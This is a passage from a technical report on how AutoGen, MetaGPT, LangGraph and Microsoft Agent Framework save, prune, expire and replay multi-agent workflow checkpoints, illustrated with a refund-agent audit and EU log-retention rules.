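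Outsiders were still submitting fixes in the spring. In March, FoundationAgents, which hosts the code, had 17 proposed changes from 2026 waiting. Four addressed security faults, one of which could let an attacker run commands through MetaGPT's Bash tool.

The company now focuses on commercial products. In February 2025 it launched MGX, a team of agents that builds software from plain-language requests, and Atoms is MGX's successor. The documentation change that added `metadata` also describes an environment for MGX in which a team leader coordinates messages. A user can bypass the leader by writing directly to one role.

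According to the same change, the fixed procedures of the original design are hard to adapt to other fields, and an interrupted procedure has to start again from the beginning. The claim about restarting contradicts DeepWisdom's recovery documentation. The published test shows a run resuming, but only with two roles and artificial actions, so anyone relying on `team.json` would need to test recovery on their own workflow.

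## How do LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework save a workflow graph?

LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework both represent a task as a graph and can save a new checkpoint after every super-step while keeping the earlier ones. AutoGen saves state only when the developer's code triggers a save, and MetaGPT leaves one file per run. With a series of checkpoints, the shop's accountants could compare the refund before and after each agent acted. To turn on checkpointing, the developer has to give LangGraph a checkpointer or Agent Framework a place to store its checkpoints.

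### Nodes, edges and state fields

A node in LangGraph is a function that receives the current state and returns changes to it. Edges determine which node runs next. A fixed edge always leads to the same node, while a conditional edge runs a function that selects the next node based on the state. The shop could use a fixed edge from the lookup node to the policy node, then a conditional edge that leads to the approval node only if the order qualifies.

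In LangGraph, an agent's role is whatever its node does. The framework doesn't require anything like AutoGen's system message or MetaGPT's goal and constraints. The policy node might send the refund rules to a model in a prompt, or apply them in ordinary code without calling a model.

The developer declares the fields of the state in advance. Each field has a channel, an object that controls how new values enter the state and how checkpoints store them. A new value normally replaces the old one, but the developer can attach a reducer that merges the two. For example, an `eligible` field with no reducer would hold only the policy agent's latest answer, while a `messages` field with a reducer that appends would hold every answer.

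LangGraph's state contains only what the nodes return. If the policy node builds its prompt internally and returns only `eligible: yes`, neither the prompt nor the model's full answer reaches the checkpoint. AutoGen would have kept the full answer as a message. How much an auditor can find therefore depends heavily on how the developer wrote each node.

Every checkpoint belongs to a thread, and the developer supplies the thread's identifier with each run. LangChain's *Checkpointers* notes that new input does not clear an existing thread. If the shop reused a customer's thread for a second refund, the `eligible: yes` from the first would still be in the state when the second began. Using one thread per refund avoids this.

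LangGraph keeps memory across threads in a store, which is separate from the graph's state. The store holds whatever records the application defines, each identified by a namespace and a key, according to IBM Developer. Someone could therefore edit the note about leniency after the refund without changing the refund's checkpoints.

### Four checkpoints from two nodes

LangChain illustrates checkpoints with a graph in which node A leads to node B. The state has a text field, `foo`, and a list, `bar`, whose reducer adds new items to the end. Node A returns "a" for both fields and node B returns "b" for both. The run starts with an empty text and an empty list, and it leaves four checkpoints:

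| Step | `foo` | `bar` | Next to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| -1 | no value yet | empty | built-in start step |
| 0 | empty text | empty | node A |
| 1 | "a" | "a" | node B |
| 2 | "b" | "a", "b" | nothing |

The last set of values shows that `bar` received two items, but not that `foo` once held "a". The checkpoint for step 1 preserves that value.

Each checkpoint also has fields that describe where it came from:

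- An identifier and a creation time.
- The identifier of its parent, the checkpoint before it. The first checkpoint has no parent.
- `source`, which is "input" for the checkpoint that receives the input, "loop" for an ordinary step and "update" for a manual edit.
- `writes`, which lists what each node returned under the node's name. At step 2 it shows that node B returned "b" for both fields.
- The tasks due to run next, with any errors or requests for human input.

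### The refund in five checkpoints

The fourth of the refund's five checkpoints, saved after the policy node and just before the payment, would look roughly like this, with short descriptions in place of longer values:

```
{
  "values": {
    "request": "refund request",
    "order": "order record",
    "eligible": "yes",
    "amount": 400
  },
  "next": ["approval"],
  "config": {
    "thread_id": "refund-1042",
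    "checkpoint_id": "checkpoint 4"
  },
  "metadata": {
    "source": "loop",
    "step": 2,
    "writes": {"policy": {"eligible": "yes", "amount": 400}}
  },
  "createdAt": "2026-11-02T10:15:31Z",
  "parentConfig": {"checkpoint_id": "checkpoint 3"}
}
```

The accountants could see that by 10:15:31 the policy node had found the order eligible and set the amount at $400, and that the approval node was next. MetaGPT's file would contain the same finding, but without a timestamp or a snapshot of the team at that point.

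If the graph ran the policy node on the claim again, each answer would have its own checkpoint, even though the `eligible` field keeps only one value.

The fifth checkpoint would contain whatever the approval node returned. If the node returned only "payment sent", the amount actually paid would be missing, as in the MetaGPT version.

If the approval node has to ask a person first, LangGraph can pause the node with an interrupt, which the checkpoint then lists among the waiting tasks. When the person answers, LangGraph restarts the node from the beginning and passes the answer to its code. The shop should make the node return the answer and the approver's name as state fields, so that both appear among the next checkpoint's values.

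A node can also contain its own graph, called a subgraph. LangGraph labels a subgraph's checkpoints with a separate namespace, made from the node's name and a unique identifier. If the lookup agent searched the order database through a subgraph of several steps, the accountants would have to look under that namespace to find each one.

### Output saved before the checkpoint

LangGraph saves each node's output as soon as the node finishes, without waiting for the rest of the super-step. If the shop added a node that fetched the customer's refund history while the lookup node searched for the order, the two would run in the same super-step. If the history node failed after the lookup node finished, the order record would already be in the `checkpoint_writes` table. When the run resumed, LangGraph would use that record and rerun only the history node. LangChain calls these saved outputs pending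 writes.

They give an auditor finer detail than the checkpoints, because they show which parallel nodes finished and what each returned. But they are not full snapshots, and LangGraph can resume only from a full checkpoint.

### Edits and forks

A developer can change a thread's state by hand with `update_state` in Python or `updateState` in JavaScript. LangGraph adds a new checkpoint with the changed values and leaves the original unchanged. If an employee corrected the refund amount from $400 to $40, the thread would contain both figures, and the second would have "update" as its source.

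LangGraph treats an edit like a node's output, so the field's reducer applies to it. If the shop had given the `amount` field a reducer that adds numbers, an edit of 40 would change 400 to 440. An edit can also name a node as its origin, which makes it harder to tell who made a change.

Edits need not start from the latest checkpoint. A developer can go back to an earlier one, change a value and let the graph continue from there, which creates a fork. Imagine that an employee investigates the disputed refund this way, by returning to the fourth checkpoint and changing `eligible` to "no". The thread would then have two branches:

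```
empty -> request -> order found -> eligible: yes -> paid 400

|

+-> eligible: no (edit) -> no payment
```

By default, a request for the thread's state returns the latest checkpoint. The accountants would get the one at the end of the lower branch, which shows no payment, although the $400 left the shop's account on the upper branch. The complete history contains both branches, but LangGraph returns it as a single list with the newest checkpoint first, so readers have to follow the parent links to tell the branches apart.

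### Why full snapshots grow so fast

Saving the whole state at every step becomes expensive when a field keeps growing, as a list of messages does. If each step adds *b* bytes, the first snapshot holds *b* bytes, the second 2*b* and the *N*th *Nb*. The total is

b + 2b + ... + Nb = b · N(N + 1) / 2

If a run adds 10 KB to a list at each of 200 steps, the final list is 2 MB. The 200 snapshots together take 10 KB × (1 + 2 + ... + 200), or about 201 MB. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the total.

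This worst case doesn't apply to every field, because some database checkpointers avoid storing unchanged values again. Each checkpoint records a version for every channel, and according to LangChain these versions only increase. LangChain's reference for its Postgres checkpointer describes a table, `checkpoint_blobs`, that stores values for lookup by channel and version, so a later checkpoint can refer to a value that is already there. The customer's request doesn't change during the refund, so it would need only one copy.

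This doesn't help with a growing message list, because every new message gives the channel a new version, and the checkpointer then stores the entire list again.

Other checkpointers store state differently. The one from the database company Aerospike stores the complete state with every checkpoint. GitLab's *Add CheckpointBlob model and migration for incremental checkpoints* describes an incremental mode in which the agent sends only the channels that changed at each step, and a reader assembles the full state from the stored pieces. An auditor who reads the database without going through LangGraph needs to know which layout it uses.

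### Storing changes with DeltaChannel

*Delta Channels* (Runkle, 2026) introduced DeltaChannel, a LangGraph channel type that stores only what each step adds to a field. It arrived in version 1.2 in May 2026 and is still in beta. According to LangChain's *DeltaChannel*, the format on disk may change, but existing threads should remain readable.

Most checkpoints hold only a placeholder for a DeltaChannel field. LangGraph keeps the new items in the stored writes and saves a full snapshot of the field from time to time. To work out the field's value at a given checkpoint, LangGraph goes back through the parent checkpoints to the nearest snapshot, collects the writes made since then, and passes them to the reducer. With a snapshot every 50 updates, for example, it rebuilds the message list as of update 73 from the snapshot at update 50 and the 23 updates after it.

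Developers can adjust the interval between snapshots. Deep Agents, LangChain's package for long-running agents, sets it to 50 updates. For other LangGraph applications, Runkle gives the default as 1,000 updates, but LangChain's reference page lists 100, so it is safer to set it explicitly if an application depends on a particular interval. LangGraph also takes a snapshot after 5,000 super-steps, even if the field has had few updates.

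In the earlier example of 200 steps and 10 KB per step, the changes take 2 MB. Snapshots at steps 50, 100, 150 and 200 add 5 MB, for a total of 7 MB instead of 201 MB. The total still grows quadratically, but more slowly. Over a very long run, the saving approaches a factor of 50, the snapshot interval. Runkle says that the changes, which grow in proportion to the number of steps, take up most of the storage at practical session lengths. In this example, that stops being true at step 100, when the two snapshots total 1.5 MB and the changes 1 MB.

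Rebuilding a field gives the right answer only if its reducer follows a rule. For an existing value *s* and two lists of updates, *x* and *y*, it must satisfy

reducer(reducer(s, x), y) = reducer(s, x + y)

where *x* + *y* means the two lists joined together. In other words, applying the updates in two batches must give the same result as applying them in one. LangGraph relies on this because it may process many steps' updates in a single call when it rebuilds the state.

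A reducer that appends messages follows the rule, but one that counts refunds by adding 1 each time it runs does not. If two refunds arrive in separate steps, the reducer runs twice and the count reaches 2. When LangGraph later rebuilds the field from both updates at once, the reducer runs once and the count is 1.

No error appears when this happens. Runkle says the result diverges from what a full snapshot would contain, but only in sessions that span a snapshot boundary, so a short test might not reveal it. An auditor could then read a refund count that the policy agent never received.

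LangGraph takes the reducer from the application's code. If the shop changes the reducer after the refund, the same stored updates may produce a different history. The auditor therefore needs the version of the code that ran at the time, even if the reducer was correct.

Threads that began before an upgrade still work. LangGraph starts from the last ordinary value and stores changes from then on, so a single thread can contain both formats.

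### LangChain's benchmark

Runkle measured the storage savings on two simulated coding sessions. A mock model gave fixed answers, and an in-memory checkpointer counted every byte written during each session.

| | Light session | Heavy session |
|---|---|---|
| Files written per turn | one of 1 KB | two of 8 KB |
| Search result per turn | 1 KB | 5 KB |
| Large search result | 82 KB every 10 turns | 100 KB every 5 turns |
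| Length | 500 turns | 200 turns |
| Storage with full snapshots | 4 GB | 5.3 GB |
| Storage with DeltaChannel | under 110 MB | 129 MB |

The saving was about 41-fold in both sessions. In the light session, it was only 6-fold after 10 turns, which fits the theory that longer sessions benefit more.

The heavy session adds about 42 KB per turn on average. With one snapshot per turn, the formula would give roughly 0.84 GB, about a sixth of the 5.3 GB that Runkle measured. The difference is probably mostly because one turn takes several super-steps, each with its own snapshot.

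These figures come from LangChain's own test, on workloads it chose to represent the problem. The storage figures are credible because arithmetic gives a saving of about the same size. But the benchmark kept everything in memory, so it doesn't show how quickly a production database could rebuild the state. The refund workflow would gain almost nothing because it has only three steps and a few short fields.

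### Does LangGraph keep only snapshots?

In February 2026, LangGraph added each saved state to the thread instead of overwriting the last one, and it also stored what each node returned. Dos Santos Filho's description of LangGraph as storing mutable snapshots, published that month, was therefore only partly right.

DeltaChannel weakens the criticism further. For the fields that use it, LangGraph keeps a list of changes and reconstructs the current value from them without running a model again. This is close to what dos Santos Filho means by deterministic replay, but it lacks his check that the result matches a stored hash.

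LangGraph still doesn't provide the full event log he proposes. Developers have to choose DeltaChannel for each field, except in Deep Agents, where it is the default for messages and files. The changes it stores are also values that nodes returned, which may reveal little about what happened. In Fowler's terms, an update to a message list resembles "add $10", but an update to the `eligible` field resembles "set the account to $110". A record of `eligible: yes` doesn't show why the policy agent changed its answer.

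### Checkpoints in Microsoft Agent Framework

In Microsoft Agent Framework, a workflow's units are executors, each of which can wrap an agent, run ordinary code or contain another workflow. Executors send messages to each other along edges, and an edge may have a condition that determines whether it delivers a message. In group chats, either a Python function or a manager agent can choose the next speaker, according to *agent_framework Package*, an older API reference.

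Executors can also read and write a shared state. In an example from Microsoft Agent Framework's *State & Checkpoints*, one executor puts a 50 MB log file in the shared state and sends the next executor only an identifier. An auditor who read only the messages would see the identifier but not the file.

The framework saves a checkpoint at the end of each super-step, after every executor in that step has finished. According to Microsoft, the checkpoint captures:

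- the current state of every executor
- messages waiting for the next super-step
- pending requests, such as a request for human approval, and responses
- the shared state

Microsoft includes periodic saving "for auditing or compliance purposes" among the uses of checkpoints. LangChain's list of uses does not mention audit.

*Visualizing and checkpointing workflows in Microsoft Agent Framework* counts two checkpoints for a workflow of two executors. By that count, the refund workflow would produce three. The first would show the order record waiting for the policy agent, the second the policy finding waiting for the approval agent, and the third no waiting messages. None would show the customer's request as a waiting message, because the lookup agent received it during the first super-step. The checkpoints would include the request only if an executor kept it in its own state or in the shared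 state.

Microsoft's Python version has built-in support for storing checkpoints in memory (where they last until the program stops), in a local folder, or in Azure Cosmos DB, Microsoft's cloud database. Developers can also write their own checkpoint storage.

Custom executors have to save their own data. In Python, the developer writes a method called `on_checkpoint_save`, which returns the executor's state, and another called `on_checkpoint_restore`, which loads it. Without the first method, checkpoints omit the executor's private data. AutoGen's custom agents have the same gap.

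Here too, each checkpoint contains the entire state, so an executor that keeps a growing list of messages makes total storage grow quadratically.

### Links between checkpoints, and a hash of the graph

Each Agent Framework checkpoint refers to the one before it, as in LangGraph. According to Microsoft's *Python 2026 Significant Changes Guide*, a prerelease of 12 February 2026 added the field `previous_checkpoint_id`. The same release removed `workflow_id` and made older checkpoints incompatible, so Microsoft told developers to regenerate or convert them before resuming a workflow.

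The checkpoint also contains a SHA-256 hash of the workflow's topology (the arrangement of executors and edges), according to a source-code comment quoted in Schneider's *Still Not Durable*. codehalwell's *Microsoft Agent Framework (Python)*, a guide checked against version 1.2.2 of the code, also lists the hash field. Neither Microsoft's page on checkpoints nor its guide to the changes mentions it. The Python version had reached 1.26.0 by November 2026, according to Releasebot's *Agent Framework Updates & Release Notes* (2026), so anyone relying on the hash should confirm that their version includes it.

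When a workflow resumes, Agent Framework compares the stored hash with that of the current graph and stops if they differ. Dev Leader's *ADR-0016*, a design note based on version 1.17, describes a compatibility check in the .NET version as well. If the shop removed its policy executor, the topology would change and the old checkpoint would no longer load, whereas AutoGen would load an old state without an error after the policy agent was removed. LangGraph's documentation does not list such a hash among its checkpoint fields.

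Because the hash covers only the structure, it should stay the same if the shop rewrites the policy agent's instructions or switches to another model. The accountants could use it to check that the same three agents were still connected in the same way, but not that the policy agent was applying the same rules.

Finding the checkpoints of one refund takes some work, because the fields that codehalwell lists include the workflow's name but no identifier for the run. If the shop processes every refund under the name "refunds", a search by name returns the checkpoints of all of them, and the most recent may belong to another customer. The accountants would have to find one checkpoint from the disputed refund and follow the links from there. The shop could make this easier by writing the order number into the shared state, which every checkpoint includes. In LangGraph, the thread identifier distinguishes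 one refund's checkpoints from another's.

The links can also form branches when a developer resumes from the same checkpoint several times with different human responses.

Schneider points out that if three executors run in parallel in a super-step and one fails, the framework loses the results of the other two and runs all three again when the workflow resumes. Schneider's company, Diagrid, promotes a competing approach to workflows, but the criticism is consistent with Microsoft's account of when the framework saves. If the shop's approval executor sent the $400 while a second executor, which emails the customer, failed in the same super-step, the latest checkpoint would be from before the payment. LangGraph would have saved the approval node's output as a pending write once that node finished.

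### The four designs compared

The table describes each framework's default behaviour. Users can configure when LangGraph saves, and custom code can make any of the four frameworks keep more or less.

| | AutoGen | MetaGPT | LangGraph | Agent Framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where an agent's role is defined | system message, description and tools, set in code | role class with a goal, constraints and actions | the code of a node | the agent or code inside an executor |
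| What decides who acts next | a manager, using a fixed order, a model's choice or a handoff | subscriptions to kinds of action | edges between nodes, some with conditions | edges between executors, or a group-chat manager |
| Shared memory | the conversation, plus optional memory stores | the environment's message history | state fields within a thread, and a store across threads | a state that executors can read and write |
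| What the framework saves | each agent's messages, the manager's thread and its position | roles, their messages and positions, and the shared history, plus project files | field values, each node's output, the next nodes and a link to the parent checkpoint | executor states, waiting messages and requests, shared state, a link to the previous checkpoint and a hash of the graph |
| When it saves | when the developer's code calls `save_state()` | when a run ends or fails with an exception | after each super-step, and after each node for its output | after each super-step |

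## Can the saved history be overwritten, deleted or lost?

Each framework can lose saved history, but in different ways. AutoGen's documented example overwrites the previous file on each save, as does MetaGPT by default. LangGraph adds new checkpoints without changing the old ones, but it can delete checkpoints on request or on a timer, and a crash can prevent it from writing the latest ones. Agent Framework leaves it to the developer to protect its checkpoints.

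### Saves that replace the previous file

Microsoft's example for AutoGen opens `team_state.json` in Python's "w" mode, which empties an existing file before writing to it. If the shop copied this code and saved after every refund, it would have one file with the team's latest state.

That file might still contain the disputed refund, because a team that handles several requests keeps adding to the same message thread. But AutoGen's `reset()` method clears the conversation, so if the shop called it between customers, the next save would erase the previous refund. If the program crashed after emptying the file but before finishing the write, the shop would lose both the old state and the new one. Putting the order number in the file name would avoid both problems.

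MetaGPT also replaces `team.json` on each run by default, so the shop would have to copy the file elsewhere after every refund.

Steps and manual edits in LangGraph add new checkpoints without changing or deleting existing ones. In the database layout that LangChain recommends, each checkpoint is a separate row. The database doesn't prevent changes to these rows, so an employee with write access could alter one directly.

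### Deleting a thread

LangChain requires every checkpointer to have a `delete_thread` method, which removes all of a thread's checkpoints and stored node outputs. It doesn't require the checkpointer to keep a record that the thread existed. If someone deleted the thread `refund-1042`, a later request for its state would return nothing, just as it would for a refund the shop had never processed.

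A checkpointer can also offer pruning, which deletes saved checkpoints. LangChain's *prune* describes two strategies. The default, `keep_latest`, keeps only the most recent checkpoint of the main graph and of each subgraph. The other, `delete`, removes every checkpoint.

Running `keep_latest` would reduce the refund's five checkpoints to one. The accountants could see the final values but not how they came about. If the policy agent had first refused the refund and then approved it, the record of the refusal would probably be gone.

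If an employee had investigated the refund by forking the thread, the newest checkpoint would belong to the fork, which ended without a payment. Pruning would then keep the fork and delete the branch on which the shop paid $400.

Not every checkpointer can prune. wangjiawei-vegetable's *Proposal* (2026), a post on LangChain's forum, points out that the open-source Postgres checkpointer doesn't implement the pruning method, so its tables grow without limit. This helps auditors, but storage costs may lead an operator to write a cleanup script, and a careless script can damage the checkpoints it keeps.

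### How pruning can empty a field

The damage occurs in fields that use DeltaChannel, such as a long list of messages. The latest checkpoint usually holds only a placeholder for such a field, and LangGraph rebuilds the value from data stored with earlier checkpoints.

A script that keeps only the latest checkpoint deletes everything the placeholder depends on. When someone opens the thread, LangGraph finds no earlier data, returns an empty list of messages and raises no error. Fields that don't use DeltaChannel survive, so the accountants might see `eligible: yes` and an amount of $400 next to an apparently empty conversation. They could easily conclude that the agents had approved the refund without exchanging any messages.

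LangChain gives three ways to avoid this:

- For each checkpoint to be kept, also keep its ancestors and their stored outputs, back to the nearest snapshot of every DeltaChannel field.
- Write a fresh snapshot into the checkpoint first, then delete the ancestors.
- Don't prune threads that use DeltaChannel.

The first two keep the current value correct, but only the third preserves the whole history. The forum proposal's version of `keep_latest` would check every requested thread before deleting anything, and would stop with an error if any of them contained DeltaChannel state.

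Copying a thread carries the same risk. LangChain warns that if someone copies only the latest checkpoint into a new thread, as an investigator might to examine it safely, its DeltaChannel fields will come back empty.

### Expiry on a timer

Applications that run on LangChain's Agent Server, which manages checkpoints for the developer, can delete threads automatically. According to LangChain's documentation, threads expire only if the developer sets a lifetime for them, in minutes. If the developer sets one without choosing a strategy, the server uses `delete`, which removes the entire thread, including the records of its runs. The alternative is again `keep_latest`. By default, the server checks for expired threads every five minutes.

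One of LangChain's examples sets the retention period to 43,200 minutes, or 30 days. With that setting, the server would delete the record of the shop's 2 November refund on 2 December, around the time the accountants began asking questions.

LangChain's documentation is inconsistent about when the countdown starts. According to the configuration guide, the countdown for `delete` begins when the server applies the setting to the thread, and later activity does not extend it. But each new run or checkpoint restarts the countdown, according to a LangChain support article. If the customer wrote again on day 20, the thread would be deleted around day 30 under the guide's rule and around day 50 under the article's. It is safest for the researcher to test the installed version and for an operator who needs the history to plan for the earlier date.

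If developers change the setting, the `delete` strategy applies only to threads created afterwards, while `keep_latest` also applies to an older thread once it has another run or update. Developers can also set a different lifetime for an individual thread, so the shop could keep the thread for a disputed refund longer.

LangGraph's store, which keeps memory across threads, has its own expiry setting, and by default reading an item restarts the countdown. If the shop set this to seven days, the note about leniency could be deleted a week after an agent last read it, while the refund's checkpoints remained. The accountants would then have the decision but not the note that may have influenced it. Some databases add another expiry setting. MongoDB's checkpointer, for instance, accepts its own lifetime in seconds.

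Traces, the records of calls and timings sent to a monitoring tool, are kept on a separate schedule. LangChain says that deleting a thread leaves its traces in LangSmith, the company's monitoring platform, until LangSmith's retention period ends. If the shop had sent traces there, the accountants might still be able to read the refund's model calls after the checkpoints were gone. Traces can also expire before the checkpoints, so an auditor should ask for both retention periods at the start.

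### What each durability mode can lose

The durability mode determines when LangGraph writes checkpoints to storage. The three modes have the same names in Python and JavaScript, but the strictest one, `sync`, works differently in each. The table combines LangChain's Python and JavaScript documentation, and adds what would probably survive if the shop's program crashed just after paying the refund.

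| Mode | Python | JavaScript | What survives of the refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| `exit` | writes when the run ends, fails with an error or pauses for a person | same | nothing |
| `async` | writes while the next step runs | same | checkpoints up to the policy finding, though recent ones may be missing |
| `sync` | finishes writing before the next step starts | starts writing during the run, but waits for unfinished writes only at the end | in Python, every checkpoint up to the policy finding; in JavaScript, the same as `async` |

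A shop that moved its code from Python to JavaScript and kept the `sync` setting would therefore lose the guarantee that the policy agent's finding is stored before the approval node starts.

In `exit` mode, LangGraph doesn't save the intermediate states even when a run succeeds, so the accountants would have no checkpoint from between the policy finding and the payment. Older code may use the `checkpoint_during` setting instead. According to LangChain, its values `True` and `False` correspond to `async` and `exit`.

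A crash early in a new thread can leave no evidence. LangChain says that if the process crashes before LangGraph has stored the first checkpoint, the thread is "indistinguishable from a thread that was never invoked". Requesting its state returns nothing, and trying to resume it produces an error about missing input. In `exit` mode, a crash at any point in the run has the same effect, so the approval agent could send $400 before the crash and leave no checkpoint. An empty result for `refund-1042` could then mean that the shop never started the refund, the program crashed, or someone deleted the thread.

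LangChain advises recording each request somewhere else before starting the graph. The shop could add a row to its own database with the order number and the time. If the row existed but the thread did not, the accountants would know that the shop had accepted the request and that the rest of the history was missing.

### A payment that the history doesn't show

Even `sync` in Python leaves a gap around the payment itself:

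1. The policy node finishes, and LangGraph stores the fourth checkpoint, which lists the approval node as next.
2. The approval node asks the payment service for a refund, and the service sends $400.
3. The program dies before the node returns its result.

The thread ends with a refund that appears to be waiting for payment, whether the program died just before or just after contacting the payment service. No durability mode records the difference, because LangGraph stores a node's output only after the node returns.

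Resuming the thread would run the approval node again and might pay the customer twice. LangChain advises developers to check for an existing result first or to use an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the payment service recognise a repeated request. If the approval agent sent `refund-1042` as the key both times, the service could reject the second payment, and its records would show the accountants that the first had gone through.

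The same precaution is necessary even when LangGraph has stored the node's output. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested this on LangGraph 1.2.9 with a two-task workflow that used no language model. Each task caused an effect, like the payment in the refund, that Khan counted outside the framework. A complete run involved five storage operations. In separate runs, Khan killed the process after each one and then resumed the workflow. In all four cases where the run was incomplete, LangGraph repeated work it had already finished.

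This conflicts with LangChain's statement that a resumed run doesn't repeat successful nodes. The statement held when one task raised an exception and the same process tried again, but not when the process died. A stored "payment sent" would therefore not guarantee that the shop's system skips the payment after a restart. Khan's result covers one version of LangGraph and may not apply to later ones, but it is a good reason to use an idempotency key.

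Pausing for human approval was safer. When Khan killed the process during such a pause, the approval request survived and the later answer triggered the action once. If a server restarted while a refund waited overnight for a manager's approval, LangGraph should still have the request.

The approved action ran twice when two processes delivered the answer at once. This could happen to the shop if the manager clicked "approve" twice and the website passed the clicks to different servers. In Khan's test, the action ran twice in all ten repetitions, with SQLite and with Postgres, and neither process reported an error. Afterwards, the stored state showed only one of the two runs. With 16 processes, a single approval triggered the action 16 times. A duplicate was possible for about as long as the approved step took to run, so a slow payment service would make one more likely.

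The accountants would find one approval and one payment in the checkpoints, but the bank statement would show two payments. They could notice the unrecorded payment only by comparing the saved history with an outside record.

Saved history can also become hard to read while still in storage. Khan gave a graph a field for a list of texts, then had a node add an empty value to it, which the field's declared type did not allow. LangGraph stored the invalid value without raising an error. When this happened mid-run, an error appeared one step later, and from then on LangGraph's own functions for reading the thread failed. An auditor would then have to read the database directly.

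### Who can reach the storage

Microsoft calls Agent Framework's checkpoint storage "a trust boundary" and tells developers to let only authorised users and services read or write the checkpoints. The framework doesn't set up these access restrictions itself. If the shop stores checkpoints in a local folder, its developers have to choose the folder, set the file permissions and decide whether to encrypt the disk. For Azure Cosmos DB, Microsoft recommends giving access only to the service that runs the workflow and replacing access keys regularly.

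Microsoft also warns developers never to load checkpoints that someone may have tampered with, because some of the data is stored in a Python format that can run code when loaded. By default, Agent Framework loads only a fixed list of safe data types, plus any the developer adds, and stops with an error if it finds any other type. An auditor who suspects tampering should therefore inspect a copy on an isolated machine, and may also need the developer's list of permitted types to load it.

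LangGraph needs similar care. Check Point Research described three flaws in LangGraph's checkpointers, which LangChain has patched, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2573* (2026) is a security advisory on how LangGraph loads checkpoints. Developers can also have LangGraph encrypt everything it saves. Encryption stops an intruder from reading the record of the refund but not from deleting it, and an auditor will need the key to read it.

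Of the five frameworks Khan tested, only AutoGen rejected tampered state with an explicit error. But it checks only whether the data is valid, so a file in which someone had changed $400 to $40 would probably still load.

Permissions and encryption make tampering less likely, but they can't show that none took place. The people with the most access are usually the system's operators, whose conduct the auditor may be examining.

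### Legal duties to keep logs

For some systems, European law will soon limit how quickly an operator may delete the history. Three articles of the EU's AI Act deal with the logs of high-risk AI systems:

- **Article 12** concerns design. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime.
- **Article 19** applies to providers, the companies that develop such a system or put it on the market under their name. As Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19* sets out, they must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Financial institutions keep them as part of the records that financial-services law already requires.
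- **Article 26(6)** applies to deployers, the organisations that use the system. appliedAI Institute gives the same minimum of six months.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as National Law Review summarises. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028.

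A system already in use before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The shop's refund system probably isn't high-risk, because deciding on refunds is not among these uses. But if a bank used the same three agents to assess loan applications, the bank and any company that supplied it with the finished system would have to make sure that the logs existed and lasted. This duty doesn't apply to LangGraph or AutoGen as software libraries, and using one of them doesn't fulfil it.

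With AutoGen or MetaGPT, the bank's developers would have to add code that keeps a copy of every run. On Agent Server, a 30-day lifetime would be far too short if the checkpoints were the bank's only logs. Six months can be as long as 184 days, so the lifetime would have to be at least 264,960 minutes, and even that might not be enough. If the countdown starts when the thread is created and activity doesn't extend it, the record of a decision made on day 180 would be deleted four days later. The bank could reduce this problem by using a new thread for each application, or remove it by setting a longer lifetime.

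The 2026 amendment also allows the EU's AI Office to order companies under its supervision to keep data that the Office needs to assess compliance. A company that received such an order would have to turn off automatic deletion for the affected threads.

### Requests to erase personal data

Data-protection law can require an organisation to delete logs rather than keep them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people ask an organisation to erase their personal data in certain circumstances, for example when the organisation no longer needs it. The right has exceptions, including for data that the organisation must keep under another law or needs for a legal claim. Article 19 of the AI Act also makes its six-month minimum for keeping logs subject to other EU and national law, "in particular" the law on personal data. How long an organisation must or may keep a particular log can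 therefore depend on the case.

Suppose the customer asks the shop to erase everything about the refund. The checkpoints contain the customer's request and perhaps a name and address. LangGraph's `update_state` can replace these with blanks in a new checkpoint, but the originals stay in the earlier ones. Pruning to the latest checkpoint removes the personal data only if the shop has blanked it first, and it would also destroy the steps that the accountants need. `delete_thread` removes the personal data along with the evidence of who approved the payment.

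None of these operations affects copies elsewhere, so the shop would also have to check the store, LangSmith's traces and any database backups for the customer's data.

The shop could make this conflict easier to manage by designing the agents to store the customer's details in a separate database and put only an order number in the graph's state. It could then erase the details and leave the sequence of decisions intact. This works only if the agents don't copy names into their messages, and the order number still counts as personal data as long as the shop can link it to the customer.

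## Can a past run be reproduced from what was saved?

LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework can return any past state they still hold, without calling a model. But by default, none of the four frameworks can replay the whole refund from its recorded model and tool outputs. They can run the agents again, but the answers may differ and the approval agent may send another $400.

| | Reconstruction | Recorded replay | Re-execution |
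|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen | the states that the developer saved | model answers only, through an optional cache | a new run with the same request |
| MetaGPT | the state at the end of the run or at the failure | none documented | a new run, or the interrupted action after a failure |
| LangGraph | every checkpoint still in storage | finished tasks when a run resumes, or a whole run through an add-on | from any checkpoint |
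| Agent Framework | every checkpoint still in storage | through an add-on | from any checkpoint |

### LangGraph's replay runs the agents again

To reconstruct a state in LangGraph, the accountants would call `get_state_history`, pick a checkpoint and read its values. What LangChain's *Use time-travel* calls replay is different. The developer runs the graph from an old checkpoint, and LangGraph keeps the results of the nodes before it but runs every node after it, with new model calls and API requests. The effect on the refund depends on the starting point:

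- **Checkpoint 2, after the request:** all three agents may run again, and the lookup agent searches today's database.
- **Checkpoint 3, after the lookup:** the policy agent judges the stored order record again. If it approves, the payment follows.
- **Checkpoint 4, after the policy finding:** the approval agent sends another $400.
- **Checkpoint 5, after the payment:** nothing happens, because no nodes are left to run.

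LangGraph doesn't reuse human answers either. If a manager approved the refund during the original run, a replay that starts before the approval pauses for a new answer. A subgraph normally counts as a single step, so a replay can start before or after it but not in the middle. Developers can change this by giving the subgraph its own checkpoint history.

LangGraph reuses recorded results when it resumes an interrupted run. Developers can extend this to individual operations within a node, such as a request to an outside service, by wrapping them in tasks. This helps with recovery, but it doesn't let an auditor rerun a completed refund from start to finish using its recorded results.

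### Loading a saved conversation

Loading a saved AutoGen state restores the messages and the speaking order but doesn't run anything. In Microsoft's example, a team writes a short poem about Lake Tanganyika. After a reset, the team can't give the poem's last line until the developer loads the saved state. It then answers through a new model call that includes the old poem in the conversation.

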